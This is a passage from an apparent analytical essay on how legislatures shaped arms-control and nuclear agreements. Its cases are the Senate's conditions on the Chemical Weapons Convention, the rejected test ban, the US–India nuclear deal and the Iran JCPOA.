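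The resolution had 28 conditions, and Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called it a document of "unusual breadth and scope" and promised to carry it out. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* says the conditions together are almost as long as the treaty. Many of them only required reports to Congress or restated the Senate's powers. The Senate removed five others that would have prevented Clinton from ratifying at all, including one that would have made him wait for Russia and another that would have required him to certify that the treaty was effectively verifiable.

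Some of the surviving conditions affected other countries more directly:

- The OPCW had to set up an independent oversight office, or the United States would withhold half its dues.
- The regular US contribution could not exceed $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress agreed.
- The president had to certify that American forces could still use riot control agents such as tear gas in several kinds of military operation, although the treaty bans them "as a method of warfare".
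- No chemical sample that inspectors took in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- If the owner of a site refused entry, the government would have to get a search warrant before inspectors could go in.

The cap on dues probably mattered least. The OPCW's whole budget was about $55 million in 2001, so the cap would have applied only if the American share had exceeded 45 percent.

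Under the treaty, a member that falls more than two years behind on its dues loses its vote, unless the cause is beyond its control. Another Senate condition declared that a refusal by Congress to appropriate the money would qualify for this exception, because Congress is beyond the control of the executive branch. The Senate was preparing to explain a broken promise the same way Schelling's tariff negotiators explained why they could not make one, by pointing to Congress.

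Countries usually exempt themselves from part of a treaty by attaching reservations, but the Convention does not allow reservations to its articles. The Senate insisted that it still had the right to attach them, though it attached none. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, certified that the United States had informed all the other members of this position. Putnam had assumed that an amendment by one country reopens the talks. The Senate avoided reopening the talks by leaving the text unchanged and giving its instructions to the president.

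### The implementing law

The treaty binds governments, but the United States needed a law to make private companies submit declarations and admit inspectors. Congress took another year and a half to pass one. Clinton vetoed an early version in June 1998 because it was attached to sanctions over Iran's missile program. In October, Congress put the chemical weapons bill into a large spending bill, which the House passed by 333 to 95 and the Senate by 65 to 29.

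The treaty's supporters had hoped to remove several provisions that the Senate Judiciary Committee had added to the implementing bill. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they expected to do so when the House and Senate met to reconcile their versions, but that meeting never took place because the bill went into a spending package unamended. Clinton could not have vetoed the bill without also vetoing a large part of the federal budget.

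The law departs from the treaty mainly in three places. Section 307 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty gives no government that right. Clinton administration officials called the provision boilerplate that would never be used. Republican Senator Pete Domenici replied that in that case it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

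Section 304 wrote the ban on exporting samples into law. Inspectors carry instruments, but a thorough analysis may need an independent laboratory approved by the OPCW. If the sample stays in the country under suspicion, other governments have to trust that country's laboratories. American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the OPCW. Smithson thought this wouldn't work, because members would have to approve the equipment and were unlikely to accept an American analysis of an American sample.

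The third departure concerns mixtures. Few plants make pure chemicals, so governments have to decide how concentrated a mixture must be before the rules apply to it. The U.S. Code sets the minimum at 10 percent for Schedule 2 chemicals and 80 percent for Schedule 3. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on 30 percent.

Suppose a plant makes 400 tons a year of a mixture that is 60 percent Schedule 3 chemical, or 240 tons of the chemical itself. If the concentration threshold is 30 percent, the plant has to declare all 240 tons and is open to routine inspection, but if the threshold is 80 percent, it has nothing to declare.

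The treaty had left its members to settle these thresholds later, so Congress wasn't breaking an agreed rule in 1998. But the members adopted a 30 percent threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals in OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000), and asked every government to apply it by January 2002. The US threshold was still 80 percent in July 2026, according to *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations.

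In 2009, the members agreed that mixtures containing more than 1 percent of any of three especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals could need declaring, depending on the quantity. The Commerce Department lowered the American threshold from 30 percent to 10 in 2023. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) explains that the department went no further because the 1998 law does not allow a lower threshold. The practical effect is small, since all three chemicals have very few commercial uses. But American officials are still bound, 25 years later, by a limit that Congress chose before the members had agreed on theirs.

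Other sections reflect Congress's concerns about inspections. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. The president must report to Congress each year on any possible industrial espionage by inspectors.

### How other countries responded

José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who headed the OPCW, told the *New York Times* in 1998 that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the convention. Two governments had already told him they would copy the ban on exporting samples.

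India passed its own law in 2000, which its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention publishes online. Section 4 lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it would harm national security or India's economic interests. The American law allows refusal only on security grounds, but for every kind of facility. Another part of the Indian law forbids inspectors to send samples to any laboratory abroad. Jonathan Tucker reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that Russia had also taken steps to copy the American exemptions.

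India's protections closely match the American provisions, which suggests that Indian legislators borrowed them, and the United States could hardly object. India might have wanted these protections anyway. It had declared a chemical arsenal after years of denying that it had one, and Smithson reports that it had resisted letting inspectors weigh containers.

European governments were angrier about the delay than about the exemptions. Without a law, the United States could not collect declarations from its chemical companies, so inspectors could not visit them and went to European plants instead. In 1999 the Europeans refused further industry inspections until the United States complied. It submitted its declaration in May 2000, three years late. The refusal may have sped up the submission, but Clinton had already assigned responsibilities to the agencies in June 1999, and their disputes over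 who would be in charge account for part of the delay. Iran, which was also late, could cite the American delay.

The exemptions' direct effect on inspections is harder to find. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first four years, and none is known to have requested one since. No president has therefore had one to refuse. Tucker thought the refusal power might discourage requests, because if the United States demanded an inspection in Iran, Iran could claim the same right to refuse. He suggested that President George W. Bush pledge not to use the power, since conservatives in Congress would probably resist repealing it.

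Some of the trouble came from American officials rather than Congress. Officials escorting inspectors at military depots argued over which munitions the inspectors could tag and once refused to lend them an electrical adapter, though no statute required either. Russia and South Korea later repeated the American arguments about tagging almost word for word.

The conditions also helped to bring the United States into the treaty. Tucker describes the implementing law as part of a deal that the administration had accepted with Senate leaders to secure ratification. It is impossible to know how many of the 74 votes depended on that deal. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) includes an essay by Smithson on how Washington "barely ratified" the treaty, which suggests that ratification was less secure than the vote count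 implied. The treaty would probably have suffered more if the United States, which had the largest chemical industry, had declined to join than it did from the American exemptions.

### Could American negotiators have cited the Senate?

American negotiators might have raised senators' likely objections to foreign laboratories and warrantless searches before 1993 and asked for treaty language to address them. They had reason to do so on searches, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and no negotiator can bargain that away. The text suits them on this point. The challenge inspection rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* require a host to give as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on searches and property. The Senate's warrant condition therefore did less damage to the bargain than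 the other two restrictions on inspectors, although a judge could still refuse a warrant for lack of evidence.

The other objections would have made poor leverage. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, when Democrats controlled the Senate. To warn about Helms's demands, they would have had to guess that an election would put him in charge of the treaty by 1997.

A more basic obstacle was that the treaty's rules are the same for every member. If the United States had won a right to refuse inspections, Iran and Russia would have had it too. An American negotiator could have said that the Senate would not accept a treaty without strict inspection, to push other governments toward more access, or that it would not accept strict inspection in the United States, to push for less. Making both arguments to the same delegates would have been difficult, though both were true of some senators. The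 resolution that Helms submitted would have required the president to certify that the treaty was effectively verifiable, and it also barred American samples from foreign laboratories.

A legislature acting after signature doesn't have this difficulty, because it writes rules only for its own territory. Suppose two countries each gain 5 from inspecting the other and lose 2 from being open to inspection. If both are open, each ends up with 3. If only one legislature exempts its own sites, its country gets 5 and the other loses 2. If both exempt themselves, both get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one with public promises. The treaty was meant to solve it by binding both countries at once, but the implementing laws recreated it.

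Domenici was in effect telling his colleagues to expect other countries to copy the United States. The argument is strongest for a country that has more to learn from inspections abroad than it has to hide at home, as the United States did. It had renounced chemical weapons, and in 1985 Congress had ordered most of the stockpile destroyed. But the burden of inspection falls on companies and agencies in legislators' own districts, while the benefit is spread over the whole country and depends on what other countries do. A proposal to inspect AI facilities could divide burdens and benefits in the same way.

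The episode showed other governments that a signed American text did not settle the terms. American officials had agreed on a 30 percent threshold, apparently in good faith, but Congress chose 80 percent. A partner that expects such changes will value American promises less, even if it is sure that the Senate will ratify.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate later rejected it outright instead of changing its terms. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that Kennedy and Khrushchev had left out of their 1963 ban.

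American negotiators had obtained much of what they wanted. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and a government may use its own satellites and other technical intelligence as grounds for requesting an inspection. It bans explosions but not the laboratory work that keeps existing weapons reliable. Members can withdraw if their supreme interests are at stake.

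In the nuclear test ban talks, the United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it, much as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China wanted a high threshold for approval. Under the compromise, 30 of the council's 51 members have to vote in favor. An accused government can therefore avoid an inspection if 22 members vote no or abstain, whereas under the chemical treaty it needs 31 of 41 members to vote to stop one.

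Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997, but Helms declined to hold hearings until the administration submitted other agreements that he wanted to defeat. Democrats pressed for action. In the autumn of 1999 Lott unexpectedly offered them a vote within days, and they accepted before discovering that they were far short of two-thirds. Sixty-two senators, including 24 Republicans, then signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few opponents blocked the postponement. On October 13 the treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 senators voting against it and one voting "present".

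Unlike the chemical treaty's supporters, the test ban's supporters did not have months to negotiate conditions with critics, or a date after which the treaty would go ahead without the United States. The test ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it, so senators who voted no were not leaving the country outside a working treaty. Their objections were also harder to meet with side promises. Clinton had already offered safeguards similar to Kennedy's, including a pledge to consider withdrawing if the weapons could no longer be certified without tests. Opponents replied that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might someday need to test again. Easier inspections might have answered the detection argument, and an American negotiator could have cited the Senate to ask China for them, but no inspection clause could have satisfied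 a senator who wanted to keep the option of testing.

As of 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said Russia was only matching the US position.

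## The US–India nuclear agreement, 2005–2010: legislatures on both sides

India had refused to sign the test ban and had also stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. American law prohibited nuclear trade with such a country, as did the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 governments that coordinated their nuclear exports. In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered to seek exceptions to both for India.

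Bush needed Congress to change the law and later to approve a detailed agreement. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh did not need India's Parliament to vote on the agreement, as The Washington Times (2007) pointed out. But his minority government depended on the support of communist and other left-wing parties, which could bring it down if he signed something they opposed.

### The bargain of July 2005

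Outlook India's *Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* sets out what each country promised. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It would also continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States would adjust its laws and work with other suppliers to allow full civil nuclear trade with India.

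A handful of senior American officials had prepared the offer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), they minimized briefings to Congress because they feared that a long review would weaken the offer. This saved time, but as a result they could not say with much authority what Congress would refuse.

Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy establishment, had no vote in Parliament, but he was a ratifier of the deal in Putnam's broad sense. On the eve of the summit, he told a meeting at Singh's hotel in Washington that the American draft was unacceptable, and several senior colleagues "pounced" on him. According to The Wire, Singh declared that Kakodkar's assent was necessary, and the two governments settled the statement only after changing the language to suit him.

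The Indian side described the problem to the Americans as political. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice recalls in her memoir, quoted by DNA, that the Indian foreign minister told her Singh "can't sell it in New Delhi". She went to Singh's hotel the next morning to make a last appeal. But in The Indian Panorama's *When Manmohan played hardball with US; threatened to call off N-deal*, Singh's adviser M. K. Narayanan says that Singh was ready to call off the deal and went ahead once the Americans accepted a figure that suited India, apparently the number of reactors it could exempt from inspection.

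All three told these stories years later and had reason to flatter themselves or Singh. But they agree that Singh was prepared to leave without a deal, and in both Indian accounts the Americans gave way. Kakodkar wrote in Rediff (2020) that he had been convinced the Americans needed India much more than India needed them, and if he was right, refusing was not very risky for India.

### Two leaders with tied hands

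Eleven days after the joint statement, Singh told Parliament that India's strategic policies were not open to discussion with any foreigner and that he would allow no shortage of material for weapons. Levine (2015), in *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, thought this statement had limited Singh's options and forced the United States closer to his position on numerous points. Levine, who had worked on the legislation as a Senate staff member, recalled that many Americans could not tell whether Singh was responding to domestic politics or trying to improve his bargaining position. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, whose book Levine was reviewing, makes a strong case that domestic politics left Singh no room for further concessions.

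An American attempt to cite Congress went badly. In January 2006 the US ambassador, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that the deal could "die in Congress" if India did not vote to refer Iran's nuclear program to the UN Security Council (CBS News' *Ambassador Warns India On Nuke Deal*). India summoned him, and the State Department called his remark a personal opinion, according to AsiaNews (2006). American officials complained to Rediff that the uproar had distracted attention from India's failure to produce a credible plan for separating its facilities (*India's lethargy could torpedo N-deal*, 2006).

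India voted against Iran the following month. The warning may have had some effect, or India may have intended to vote that way anyway. Mulford's forecast about Congress was plausible, but he made it in public and about a matter outside the agreement. Singh could not be seen to give in to it while he depended on left-wing parties that already suspected him of following American orders.

Congress set its own terms in December 2006 with the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act*, usually called the Hyde Act, which allowed Bush to waive the old restrictions for India. The House passed its version by 359 to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. Bush first had to determine that India had a credible separation plan, that it had completed the steps toward permanent IAEA safeguards, and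 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed by consensus to permit the trade. The waiver would lapse if India tested another weapon.

This was close to Schelling's tariff example, but Bush loosened the constraint when he signed the Act on December 18. In his *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy* (Bush, 2006), he said he was not adopting the policy statements in section 103. Indian negotiators could therefore treat that section as one he might be willing to ignore.

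On the same day, Singh told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that the assurances he had given Parliament in August "will constitute our guidelines" for the remaining talks (Singh (2006), in *Excerpts of Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh's intervention in the Lok Sabha*). He added that India could not accept conditions beyond those the two governments had already agreed to. In July 2007, the negotiators completed what officials call a 123 agreement, named after the section of US law that requires one.

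### Reprocessing rights

Reprocessing separates plutonium and unused uranium from spent reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in bombs or, as Indian scientists planned, to fuel more reactors. The United States had never let India reprocess spent fuel from Tarapur, a power station it had supplied, and Indian negotiators insisted on consent this time. Only the European Union and Japan had comparable freedom to reprocess American fuel, as World Nuclear News' *123 Agreement could see IAEA-controlled reprocessing* (2007) explained. The Hyde Act restricted sales of reprocessing equipment to India but did not forbid consent to reprocess.

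The compromise is in Article 6 of the agreement, which the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) reproduces. The United States gave its consent, but the consent would take effect only once India had built a new plant under safeguards and the two governments had agreed on procedures. Under Article 14, either government could later suspend those procedures in "exceptional circumstances", a term the agreement left undefined.

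Singh told the Lok Sabha in August 2007 that India's reprocessing rights were "permanent in nature" (Singh, 2007, in *The Prime Minister made a statement regarding Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation*). The State Department told Congress that they were not permanent. Both descriptions had some basis, since the consent had no expiry date but either government could suspend its use.

The ambiguity mainly let the two governments postpone agreeing on reprocessing procedures. They settled these in July 2010, after Singh had survived his confidence vote and Congress had approved the agreement. India got permission for at least two new plants instead of one, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States and India sign an agreement on reprocessing* (2010). Chellaney's *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) reported that the United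 States kept a right to suspend its consent, including on national security grounds.

### Fuel supply

After India's 1974 test, the United States stopped supplying fuel to Tarapur. Singh's negotiators wanted to prevent this from happening again, and in March 2006 Bush gave them several assurances. The United States would support an Indian fuel reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would gather friendly suppliers such as Russia and France to restore them, and India could take "corrective measures" of its own.

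Congress objected to much of this. Under section 103 of the Hyde Act, any reserve was to match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", and if the United States ended its own supplies, it would try to stop other countries from replacing them. Bush had declined to adopt this section.

The negotiators put the March assurances into Article 5.6, which covers "any disruption of fuel supplies". But the United States promised only to "support an Indian effort" to build the fuel reserve, without stating its size. Nobody defined "corrective measures", which might have meant buying fuel elsewhere or removing reactors from safeguards. Article 2 also lets each government apply the agreement according to its own laws.

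Singh told Parliament that the agreement reflected the assurances in full. The State Department gave Congress a narrower interpretation in answers that *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008) quotes at length. It called the assurances "important Presidential commitments" but said they covered disruptions that were not India's fault, such as those caused by a trade war or a supplier's failure to deliver, and were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test.

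The text does not settle the matter. Article 16's list of provisions that survive termination includes India's corrective measures but omits the American promises on the reserve and the friendly suppliers. That favors the American interpretation of the promises and the Indian interpretation of the corrective measures. However, Article 14 states that its rules on ending cooperation are not meant to reduce either side's rights under any part of Article 5.6. Ambiguity probably helped the negotiators more here than on any other term, because a plain promise of fuel after a test would have conflicted with the Hyde Act, and a plain refusal would have broken Singh's word to Parliament.

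### An Indian test

No Indian government could easily have signed a promise never to test nuclear weapons again, and Congress had already decided that a test would end the waiver. The agreement therefore does not mention testing. Either government may terminate it on a year's notice for any stated reason, stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail, and ask for the return of equipment and fuel it supplied. Both agreed to consider whether the events prompting such a step resulted from a "changed security environment" or were a response to other states' actions, which would cover an Indian test that followed one by Pakistan.

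Singh could truthfully say that nothing in the agreement would "tie the hands of a future Government" that wanted to conduct a nuclear test, and the State Department could truthfully say that the United States had a clear right to end cooperation if India did so. Because the agreement did not mention testing, each government could emphasize its own freedom to act.

The two governments still disagreed about what would follow. Squassoni and her colleagues noted that Indian officials expected a one-year cooling-off period, whereas the State Department said the United States could stop all cooperation immediately.

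### The secret answers and the confidence vote

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee suspected that the administration had obscured such differences, and in October 2007 they sent the State Department 45 questions. The department answered in January 2008 but asked the committee to keep the answers confidential, though they were not classified. *State Department Answers on India* (Lewis 2008) quotes *The Washington Post*'s explanation that the debate in India "could have toppled" Singh's government.

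Singh was already in trouble with the Left. When he presented the agreement to the Lok Sabha, left-wing members walked out over the Hyde Act's "harmful provisions". Congress had stated, for example, that a country receiving this treatment should have a foreign policy "congruent to that of the United States". Such language didn't bind India, but it made the deal harder to defend there. Conditions that might have given American negotiators more leverage also reduced Singh's chances of getting the agreement through.

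In July 2008 Singh decided to take India's safeguards agreement to the IAEA, and the Left withdrew its support. He won the confidence vote on July 22 by 275 to 256, and would have lost if ten members had changed sides.

The Samajwadi Party, a regional party, had rescued Singh. By Levine's account, it did so mainly because it needed his Congress Party's help in elections in its home state of Uttar Pradesh. To win its votes, the government also had to reassure the party's Shiite Muslim voters that India would keep close relations with Iran, even though the US Congress had wanted the agreement to bring India closer to American policy on Iran.

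Howard Berman, the committee's new chairman, published the answers on September 2, six weeks after the vote and two days before the Nuclear Suppliers Group met to consider India's exemption. About 20 of the group's members had already proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft. *In Secret Letter, Tough* (Kessler, 2008) reports that the answers showed the United States had stricter terms for its own trade with India than it was asking the group to adopt. The group nevertheless granted the exemption within days.

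In *The Hindu*, the journalist Siddharth Varadarajan accused the United States of negotiating in "manifest bad faith" (*The Bush-Berman bombshell and the ghosts of Tarapur*, Varadarajan, 2008). He thought India would be foolish to spend billions on American reactors whose fuel supply might stop. He noted that the Indian government had not disputed the State Department's claim that India shared its interpretation of a "disruption".

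That silence suggests that Indian officials may not have been deceived. They had read the Hyde Act, which made clear that a nuclear test would end the waiver. Members of the Indian Parliament had the least information, having voted on the government's survival without seeing what the State Department had told Congress.

Congress approved the agreement that autumn but made it subject to the Hyde Act and other American laws (Chellaney (2008), in *Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India*). Under US law, this favored the State Department's interpretation. The agreement took effect on December 6, 2008.

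### India's liability law

The Indian Parliament, which had not voted on the agreement, did more than Congress to reduce the agreement's value to American companies. Under the usual international rules, a nuclear plant's operator pays for accident damage, up to a limit, and its equipment suppliers do not. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 let an operator recover money from a supplier whose equipment had defects, including hidden ones. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, this exposed suppliers to open-ended liability and was a key reason foreign reactor companies stayed away.

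In 2015 the two governments tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that the pool attracted little interest because companies worried about the cost and the remaining liability. Nicholas Burns, a former chief American negotiator, wrote in 2014 that the liability law had "scuttled" the nuclear deal.

India replaced the law in December 2025. The new act, known as SHANTI, also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). In most cases, an operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it. In August 2026 the government published draft rules for consultation that would, among other things, require operators to carry insurance or other financial security (Jacob, 2026, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial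 safeguards*). The American nuclear industry was preparing detailed comments that month (The New Indian Express, 2026, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*).

### How well the models fit

Singh was more tightly constrained than Bush, so Tarar's model predicts better terms for India. The Hyde Act passed by large majorities, and Levine saw little sign that Bush let worries about Congress limit his choices. *The Washington Times* judged that India got nearly everything it wanted, including rights to stockpile and reprocess fuel.

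But Bush also badly wanted the agreement as the centerpiece of a new relationship with India, and a negotiator who is eager for a deal tends to make concessions regardless of the other side's parliament. Both explanations predict US concessions, so this case can't show how much India's parliament or Bush's eagerness contributed to them.

Models of public promises fit this case less well. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, when both leaders make such promises, one falls short and suffers politically at home. In 2007 each government told its own legislature that it had obtained what it needed. Both could do this because the text allowed two interpretations, whereas in the models everyone can see how the gains were divided. The damage came later, when Berman published the answers and Indian critics concluded that American assurances were unreliable.

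Iida's warning about negotiators who misjudge their own ratifiers better fits the narrow survival of Singh's government. But the models generally assume that ratifiers vote on the terms. The Left objected to closer relations with the United States, an objection no fuel clause could have resolved, and the Samajwadi Party was concerned with politics in Uttar Pradesh. Better terms probably helped Singh more with the scientists than with the members of Parliament who decided whether his government survived.

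The models also end with ratification, so they don't account for later legislation such as the nuclear liability law India passed in 2010. The US Congress had anticipated the liability issue. Section 103 of the Hyde Act made it American policy to get India to join an international convention on nuclear liability, but Bush declined to adopt that section, and the 123 agreement has no clause on liability.

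## The Iran nuclear deal, 2013–2018: a constraint that lowered the value of the offer

George W. Bush got Congress to relax the law for India before he finished negotiating the agreement. Barack Obama could not expect Congress to do the same for Iran. Between 2013 and 2015, his officials offered relief from sanctions that Congress had written into law, while many members of Congress wanted to tighten them. The Iranians could see that Obama might not be able to deliver lasting relief, and this affected what they demanded and conceded.

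### Nuclear limits for suspended sanctions

Iran was enriching uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. In November 2013 it agreed to pause parts of its program in return for limited sanctions relief while it negotiated with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany. The seven countries completed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on July 14, 2015. The agreement let Iran continue to enrich, which had always been its main condition, but only within limits and under inspection.

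Iran had to act before most of the sanctions relief arrived. According to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium, dismantled much of its equipment and filled a reactor core with concrete. International inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and the United States and the European Union then suspended their nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran. The United States largely kept its embargo on American companies' business with Iran.

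A president can cancel sanctions that rest only on an executive order. But Congress had put many of the most damaging ones, including penalties on foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, into statutes that only Congress could repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) explains that a president may waive most of these sanctions but can end them only under strict conditions. Under a 2010 law, for example, he must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has given up its ballistic missiles and any nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The JCPOA did not deal with terrorism, so Obama could not have made that certification even if Iran kept every promise.

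He therefore offered waivers. These were renewable and lasted 120 to 180 days, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American group that supported the deal. Under *Annex V*, the deal's timetable, the EU would terminate its main economic and financial sanctions once inspectors had verified Iran's first steps, whereas the United States would "cease the application" of its statutes. The administration would not ask Congress to end those statutes until eight years after the deal took effect, unless inspectors concluded sooner that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Until then, presidents would have to issue 16 to 24 consecutive waivers for each sanction, and Obama would be in office for only the first few.

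### What the Americans said, and to whom

In public, American officials put more effort into warning Congress not to disrupt the talks than into warning Iran about what Congress might do. In July 2014 Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that new sanctions legislation could "potentially derail negotiations" (Al-Monitor, 2014). At the same hearing, according to The Iran Primer's *US Negotiator Warns Against New Sanctions*, she said that the executive branch had the authority to make a deal without a vote to affirm it. In January 2015 Obama asked Congress to hold off and promised to veto any new sanctions bill (RFE/RL, 2015).

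These statements made it harder for the president to claim that Congress prevented him from making concessions, because he had said that he needed no approval and would veto interference. The pending bills may still have helped him, because they suggested that Iran would face heavier sanctions if the talks failed.

The best evidence of what the two sides said to each other is Sherman's memoir of the talks, *How We Got the Iran Deal*. She recalls that the Iranians raised the subject, occasionally asking how they could be sure a deal would last when most Republicans opposed it and might win the White House in 2016. She would ask in return what would happen if hard-liners regained power in Iran, and this usually ended the discussion. She thought it should end there, because she expected Iranian violations to be the greater danger.

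Congress apparently affected the terms. The Nation's *Will Congress get in the Way of an Iran Deal?* describes a *Los Angeles Times* report that Iran had dropped its demand for immediate relief from all nuclear sanctions because it recognized that Obama would have to lift them piecemeal. If this is right, Iran conceded on timing because of a real legal limit it could check for itself, much as Schelling would have predicted.

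Iranian negotiators also looked for relief that Congress could not obstruct. In *The Catch in Lifting Sanctions Against Iran*, Washington Institute analyst Michael Singh (2014) noted that they were reportedly pressing for the early removal of UN sanctions. He thought they wanted this done under a friendly president because a later one could block it with the American veto in the Security Council. In his view, the Iranian demand and the American offer to suspend sanctions were both ways of getting around Congress. Iran got much of what it wanted on UN sanctions, because the deal ended the earlier resolutions once Iran completed its first steps, though they could return if Iran seriously broke its commitments.

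### The letter from 47 senators

On March 9, 2015, days before negotiators were due to meet again, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton, a first-term senator from Arkansas, organized it. The senators explained that without congressional approval, a deal would be only an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen", and that future Congresses could change its terms (JTA's *Nuclear agreement could end when Obama leaves office, 47 senators threaten* (2015)).

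Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, publicly called the senators' letter a "propaganda ploy" and said that revoking an agreement would violate international law (Rome, 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*). According to the legal blog Opinio Juris, the senators had described American law very accurately. Zarif's point about international law was more debatable. Just Security describes the JCPOA as non-binding, but the law firm Gibson Dunn considers that a Security Council resolution made it binding on all UN members.

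When American negotiators warned Panama about the Senate, they said which payments Congress would refuse, so Panama could respond by asking for less money. Cotton's letter, by contrast, named no terms that would satisfy its signers, so Iran had no concession to offer in reply. It could only lower its estimate of how long a deal would last, which gave it reason to concede less to get one.

The talks resumed the following week. Seven Republican senators had declined to sign, including Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and was working on a bill to let Congress review any deal.

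### The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act

The administration resisted Corker's approach until it became clear that many Democrats supported it too. Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015. The act required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days and barred him from relaxing statutory sanctions while Congress reviewed it. The review normally lasted 30 days, but it lasted 60 if the agreement arrived between July 10 and September 7. This gave the negotiators a reason to finish by early July, but they finished on July 14.

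If Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval, the president could not relieve Iran of statutory sanctions under the agreement. But he could veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Under the Act, Obama therefore needed the support of only 34 senators, or a little over a third of the House, whereas a treaty would have required 67 senators.

According to Hurst's *The Iranian Nuclear Negotiations as a Two-Level Game* (2016), opponents of the deal had 54 Republican senators and needed 13 Democrats, but got four. In the House they needed more than 40 Democrats and got 25. The September deadline passed without a resolution of disapproval. Hurst thinks the opponents' tactics hurt them, since the open letter, a speech to Congress by Israel's prime minister and aggressive lobbying all angered Democrats who might have joined them.

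The deal therefore survived with 58 of 100 senators against it. The Act's voting rule made American ratification much easier than a treaty vote would have, so Iran could learn little from ratification about whether the United States would keep its promises after Obama left office.

The Act also gave American negotiators less leverage than its name suggests. PBS reported in April that even if Congress rejected a deal, Obama could still do enough on his own, combined with European and UN sanctions relief, to carry it out. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that month that he was negotiating with the major powers "and not with the Congress" (The Forward's *Iran Insists Congress Won't Derail Nuclear Deal*). But he was speaking to a domestic audience, and his negotiators' questions to Sherman suggest they were less relaxed about American politics.

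### Iranian negotiators and the Majlis

Iran had already backed out of one agreement because of opposition at home, although Putnam expected authoritarian governments to have more freedom from domestic pressure. In October 2009 it agreed to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a research reactor. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's rivals attacked the deal, including Rouhani, who called it "illegal". According to Hurst, many of them cared less about the terms than about denying Ahmadinejad a success. Western officials made matters worse by telling their own publics how much the deal would weaken Iran. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, withdrew his support, and the agreement collapsed.

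Zarif made a similar complaint before the talks on a comprehensive deal began. Sherman had told senators that Iran had no need for an underground enrichment plant, and Wilner's *US and Iranian diplomats trade barbs ahead of talks* reports that Zarif said her testimony had "hindered" diplomacy. An argument meant to calm one country's legislature could therefore provoke opposition in the other country.

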